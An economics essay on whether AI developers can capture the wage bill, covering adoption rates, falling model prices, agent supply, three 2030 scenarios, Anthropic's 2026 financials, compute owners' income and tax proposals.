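Adoption is slow so far. Korinek and colleagues cite census surveys from late 2025 in which 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. They assume that AI handles only 10 percent of the work it could do, because those firms use it for only some of their work. According to PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, handle about 1 percent of the roughly $20 trillion of work exposed to AI. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, published in August 2026, one in five American workers said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor, which suggests that habits are changing.

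Cunningham argues that output could grow quickly even if adoption is slow. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a half-life of 20 years. If potential output doubles annually, it is 32 times its starting level after five years, and 3.5 percent of that gap is more than the original economy. But potential output can double every year only if capital keeps up. In the low-substitution example, potential output stops at three times its starting level, so closing 3.5 percent of the gap adds just 7 percent of the original economy.

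### How fast the price is falling

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance, has fallen about 13-fold a year. That estimate comes from an Epoch study of the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, which Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a difficult science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

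The cost of a given level of performance falls at rates that range from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level is first achieved to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold. Those models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer.

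A broader price index shows a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared list prices across the whole market with the capability of the models on sale. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price of a completed task, but the task data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result.

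The Epoch and Zhu figures are compatible because they describe different purchases. A company that needs a fixed standard of work can save a great deal by switching to the cheapest adequate model, while one that always buys the best model may pay more each year for better work. Supporters of the wage-bill argument can therefore hope that sellers keep prices up by continually offering better models. That becomes harder once an AI does a job well enough that the employer has no use for a better one.

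### Whether buyers will want so much work

The supply of AI work may soon be very large. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable current models at the same time. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate the number of AI chips from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits their production, and multiply it by the number of agents each chip can run. Since agents work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. On a cheaper open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would supply as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

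The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If all the agents worked for American employers, they would multiply that workforce by eight at the top of the range for the best models, as in the two examples above. The comparison counts only hours, and an hour of an agent's work can be worth much more or much less than a person's. It also assumes data centers are ready in time.

Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, or 4 to 9 percent of the world wage bill. But if the leading developers' revenue continued its recent fivefold annual growth, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If customers spent only that much, companies would have to cut prices by 60 to 80 percent to sell all of that fifth, and Li and Bye warn of a possible glut.

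There is no sign of a glut yet. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Supply was also growing quickly. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown far faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. PitchBook reports that Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, about 330 times as many as two years earlier.

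If developers' revenue grows fivefold a year while the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold, the formula for a single market gives an elasticity of about 1.6, which would suggest highly elastic demand. But this calculation attributes all of the growth to the price cuts, even though the models also became much better and could do work that nobody could buy from an AI before.

Growing demand for AI also does not imply growing demand for the work. In the translation example, with an elasticity of 0.5, AI's sales could grow a hundredfold, from $32 million to $3.2 billion, as it took over the market, while total spending on translation fell by two-thirds. AI revenue can therefore grow rapidly today even if the final market is much smaller than the present wage bill. A better test would track total spending on people and AI in an occupation where AI already does most of the work.

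### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios for how AI might change the American economy by 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely employers use it and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. Except for growth and the labor share, the figures below are differences from an economy without AI.

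| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total income of workers | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
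| Total income of capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Even in the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. Office workers lose 31 percent of their combined pay through lower wages and fewer jobs, while other workers gain nearly the same amount because their labor has become scarce. Almost all of the additional output goes to capital, which in this model includes AI. In an economy of today's size, that would be an extra $10 to $11 trillion a year, nearly three times what office workers lose. Most of the new income therefore comes from extra production, which supports the view that AGI's prize isn't limited to existing wages.

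AI sellers would receive only part of that money. The model does not separate computing equipment from other capital, and much of the extra income pays for a capital stock that is 56 percent larger. The scenarios also stop at 2030 and leave out rapid progress in robotics, so they describe a partly automated economy and don't show what full AGI would do.

The effect on wages depends heavily on how readily investors supply more capital. In the main version of the model, they supply 3 percent more when the return on capital rises by 1 percent, and the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 10 percent higher than without AI. If they supply only 1 percent more, the average wage ends up 9 percent lower. If they supply any amount at the old return, it ends up 30 percent higher. Total capital income rises by similar amounts in the last two cases, about 78 percent and 82 percent, but to earn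 it investors must expand the capital stock by 34 percent in the first and 82 percent in the second.

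## Who would receive the money

Suppose an accountant earns $100,000 a year, and an AI that does the job equally well costs $1,000 a year to run. If only one company has such a system, it could charge almost $100,000. If a rival sells an equally good one, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $1,000. Employers then save about $99,000 per job. They compete too, so they pass much of the saving on to their own customers through lower prices, and most of the gain ends up as consumer surplus.

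If a rival system costs about $1,000 a year and customers would pay $5,000 more for a better one, the seller of the better system can charge about $6,000. The seller's margin depends on its lead over the next-best system, and the salary of the accountant the system replaces sets only an upper limit. This is the main problem with the premise that AI companies will keep a large part of the wage bill.

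If developers charge little more than it costs to run a model, they can't recover the cost of training it. Some would have to merge or quit, and the survivors could then raise their prices. Open-weight models limit how far prices could rise, because customers can run a free model themselves, but someone has to keep paying to train those models too.

### What innovators have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of new technology goes to the companies that introduce it. Profits should rise with productivity if these companies keep the savings, and prices should fall if competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Nordhaus fitted equations for this relationship to data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and concluded that producers had kept a "minuscule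 fraction" of the benefits.

*What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, reports that innovators receive 2.2 percent of the total surplus, the value of innovations above the cost of producing them. Nordhaus reached that figure by estimating that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that their share then shrank by about 20 percent a year.

Suppose some work now costs $30 trillion a year, and AI can do it for $3 trillion, including an ordinary return on the equipment. The yearly gain is $27 trillion. If profits followed Nordhaus's pattern, innovators would keep $1.9 trillion of that gain in the first year and about $0.2 trillion in the eleventh. These profits would come on top of the ordinary return, so even a small share of the gain could make early investors rich.

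The estimate is an average across the whole economy and includes many small improvements that rivals could easily copy. It is a poor guide to a single company with an unusually strong position, and the data end before the largest internet platforms matured. Still, it is a useful warning about how much innovators usually keep. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests that investors may have fed the dot-com bubble by overestimating that share.

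### Graylin's case against a windfall

Graylin expects that the first company to reach AGI will miss the windfall for similar reasons, and cites Cisco as a precedent. Cisco sold the equipment that carried internet traffic, and in March 2000 it became the world's most valuable company. Its shares then lost more than 85 percent of their value in two years and did not regain their peak until December 2025, even though the internet grew as enthusiasts had predicted. The example shows that investors can overpay for a sound business, but it is weaker evidence that Cisco failed to capture value, because its revenue kept growing.

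Graylin also draws on a study, written with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson, of 51 successful corporate AI projects. Projects in which the AI worked alone and passed difficult cases to people had a median productivity gain of 71 percent. The median was 30 percent where people had to approve the AI's work. Companies using the same technology got very different results, so Graylin credits the gains to how the companies are organized. He expects the companies to keep the gains at first and consumers to benefit later. But a productivity gain doesn't by itself show how a company and its AI seller divided the money.

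The price comparison is stronger evidence. In June 2026, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Graylin cites a Stanford report that found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between American and Chinese models. Six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, were Chinese and open.

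Those prices are half a year old, and OpenRouter handles only part of the market. A small gap in test scores can also become a large gap in practice. If a cheap model makes twice as many mistakes on a long task, the employer may spend more on checking the work than it saves on tokens.

### What Anthropic keeps

Many customers have kept paying the higher price. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it was a year earlier, according to its amended filing of November 2. The figures below are from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

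| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. Those charges came to $2 billion in the third quarter (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. That margin is respectable for such a fast-growing company but far below a monopolist's.

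Price competition has begun to affect Anthropic's revenue. The company told investors that price cuts on new models and contract discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion instead of $6 billion.

A much larger sum goes to suppliers. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, or 48 percent of its revenue (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Chips and other equipment make up about 80 percent of a data center's cost, so cloud companies pass much of what they receive on to chipmakers. Cloud companies also earn fees as middlemen. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also own shares in Anthropic, so they gain if its value rises.

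Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $68 billion a year. If compute spending stays at half of revenue, sales must average about $210 billion a year over the period, more than Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach by the end of the decade. Some of the money will buy equipment that lasts beyond 2030, so this somewhat overstates the burden.

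In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo predicted that most of the value would go to AI developers' customers and suppliers, because customers can switch developers at once and each supplier holds a monopoly. Investors were more hopeful about developers in November, when Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

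### Whether a lead can last

Supporters of the wage-bill argument give several reasons why AI companies might keep more of the money in future. These include the hope of always having a better model to sell, and switching costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in 6 to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last longer. A bank that has built Claude into its software and trained its staff may not move to a slightly better or cheaper model.

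The evidence on whether customers switch AI providers is mixed. Rijo reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is clearer evidence of satisfaction than of lock-in, since spending on AI was rising everywhere. Many customers pay by usage, without a long commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes slower third-quarter growth partly to Anthropic's models falling behind in practical quality, which suggests that customers switch when a rival improves.

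Scarce compute can also keep prices high, because a rival that undercuts a seller needs chips to serve the customers it gains. But much of the benefit goes to whoever owns the chips. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. The long contracts let Anthropic keep some of the benefit if the shortage continues, but they become a liability if a glut follows. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts described in its first filing.

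A more ambitious reply is that AI may soon improve itself faster than rivals can copy it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan that depends on this, with Anthropic losing to its rivals if the plan fails. The amended filing warned that Anthropic might "imminently" reach what it defines as progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Faster progress would make a short lead more valuable. If research sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current pace.

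Rivals may still catch up. Fried reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts suspect that many of these customers were practicing distillation, which means asking a model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it could not sell access to it.

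So far, customers pay a large premium for better models, which is not what one would expect from Graylin's argument, and suppliers take much of that premium. The appeal to self-improvement is the only reply that could support a share of the wage bill far above what Nordhaus's estimate implies, but nobody has yet shown that self-improvement produces a lasting lead.

### When income goes to the owners of compute

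If developers keep little of the money, others receive the rest. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and their total capacity keeps growing. Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

In the model, a worker can't earn more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If a unit of compute produces $2 of output an hour and a bookkeeper's work takes 10 units, the bookkeeper's wage can't exceed $20 an hour. People may keep some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but the same limit applies because employers would automate any job that paid more.

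When people work only in jobs that AI also does, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Labor's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), where Q is the amount of compute in machines and H is the amount it would take to replace all human workers. Workers receive half of all income if machines supply as much compute as people do, and 1 percent if machines supply 99 times as much. Their total pay is A × H in both cases, where A is the output of one unit of compute, so they don't become poorer as their share falls.

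Restrepo's figures suggest that the change could take some time. He estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations per second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have thousands to millions of times the computers' capacity. If that capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate, it would match the brains' in roughly 9 to 17 years. The change would come sooner if AI could do a person's work with less computing than a brain uses, as Li and Bye's estimate of up to 171 million agents by the end of 2027 suggests.

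In this model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument fails if the zone must compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy, the danger Barnett describes. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

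Restrepo's model is unfavorable to AI developers as well as workers. It treats AGI as knowledge that everyone can use, so the income goes to the owners of compute and the inventor of AGI gets nothing extra. The owners' income comes from new output, since total wages don't fall.

### Electricity or social media

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, says AI could resemble electricity, whose gains spread across the economy, or social media, whose gains go to a few companies.

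Electricity made factories and homes far more productive, but power companies received only a small part of the benefit. Social media companies keep more because users don't want to leave the network their friends are on. An accounting firm gains little from using the same AI as its competitors, so in this respect AI looks more like electricity. But training costs an enormous amount and AI might be able to improve itself. Both favor a small number of sellers, which could keep more of the benefit.

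Workers might not do well even in the electricity case. Goods could get cheaper and profits could rise at thousands of companies while wages stagnated. People who own shares would then gain from both the higher profits and the lower prices, while everyone else would gain only from the lower prices.

Labor's share of income is already falling in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in September that it was near 50 percent, and quoted the economist Gregory Daco as saying it could fall further. Estimation methods differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues use.

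Daco attributed the productivity gains behind the decline to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. In his view, AI had so far only helped concentrate gains further in a few companies. The labor share also fell between 2000 and 2010, long before companies could buy AI that did office work.

### Whether anyone could buy the output

Critics often object that workers without wages can't buy what AI produces. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares such an economy to a failing heart, because money collects in one place and doesn't circulate.

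Graylin cites a model by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas that makes the objection more precise. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 at one of ten companies and spends it equally among all ten. If the employer replaces the worker with AI, it saves the whole salary but loses only $5,000 in sales, while the other nine lose a combined $45,000. Each company therefore has a reason to automate more than is good for the companies as a group.

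But the company may pay part of the $50,000 to an AI seller, cut its prices or pay larger dividends, and the recipients can spend or invest the money. Building data centers also creates demand. Total spending falls if the new recipients save more than businesses want to invest, but governments and central banks can often offset the drop. Imas and the economist Philip Trammell discussed the issue with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel under the heading "Why demand collapse is unlikely."

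The economy would more likely produce different things. Graylin cites an estimate that the top 10 percent of American earners already account for 49 percent of consumer spending. If income shifted further toward owners, companies would make more of what owners want and less of what former workers need. How many people lived well would depend on who owned shares and compute, and on taxes and transfers.

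### Taxes, shared ownership and resistance

If AI sellers collected the entire $60 trillion wage bill and output stayed the same, the sellers would gain what workers lost, minus the cost of running the AI. The world would be no richer, apart from the workers' free time. New output, by contrast, can make owners richer without making workers as a group poorer, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

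The closer the prize is to a pure transfer, the more resistance investors should expect. Workers and their families make up most of the electorate, and they can demand taxes, licensing rules or limits on dismissal. Graylin reports that a Chinese court has already ruled that an employer must try to retrain or reassign a worker before dismissing them just because AI can do the job.

Graylin also cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that no government had survived a campaign in which 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. AI threatens the jobs of far more people than that, but people can lose their jobs without joining a mass protest, so the comparison is weak evidence of how likely an uprising is.

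Economists have proposed several ways to share the gains. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on automation, which would make each company pay for the sales that other companies lose when it automates. Graylin suggests collecting such a tax through a charge on tokens, higher taxes on data centers or a levy on companies that cut many jobs. A charge on tokens would be hard to collect from companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

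*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares taxes under competition and monopoly. Its model has three groups of workers: those AI can replace, those who build AI, and those, such as nurses, who neither build AI nor can be replaced by it. As AI improves, pay falls for the first group, rises faster than output for the second and keeps pace with output for the third.

When AI sellers compete, they make no excess profit to tax, so the government taxes the people who build AI and pays those whom AI replaces. The tax rate needed to keep the replaced workers at their old standard of living rises at first, then falls once the economy has grown so much that a small tax is enough. Giving these workers an equal share of the growth requires a tax rate that keeps rising.

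A monopolist charges more for AI, so employers use less of it. Fewer workers lose their jobs to AI and wages fall less, but the economy also produces less. Early on, even a heavy tax on the monopolist's profits raises too little to compensate the workers whom AI replaces. Later, a tax on those profits is enough by itself. Jackson and Kanik assume that companies build AI with labor alone, so their model leaves out the owners of chips and data centers, who receive most of the income in Restrepo's model.

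Taxes on profits would also weaken the case for the original investment. If the government took half the profit when AGI succeeded and returned nothing to investors when it failed, the chance of success would have to be about twice as high for the same spending to break even. National taxes are limited too, because a country whose workers lose income to foreign AI companies may have little power to tax those companies' owners.
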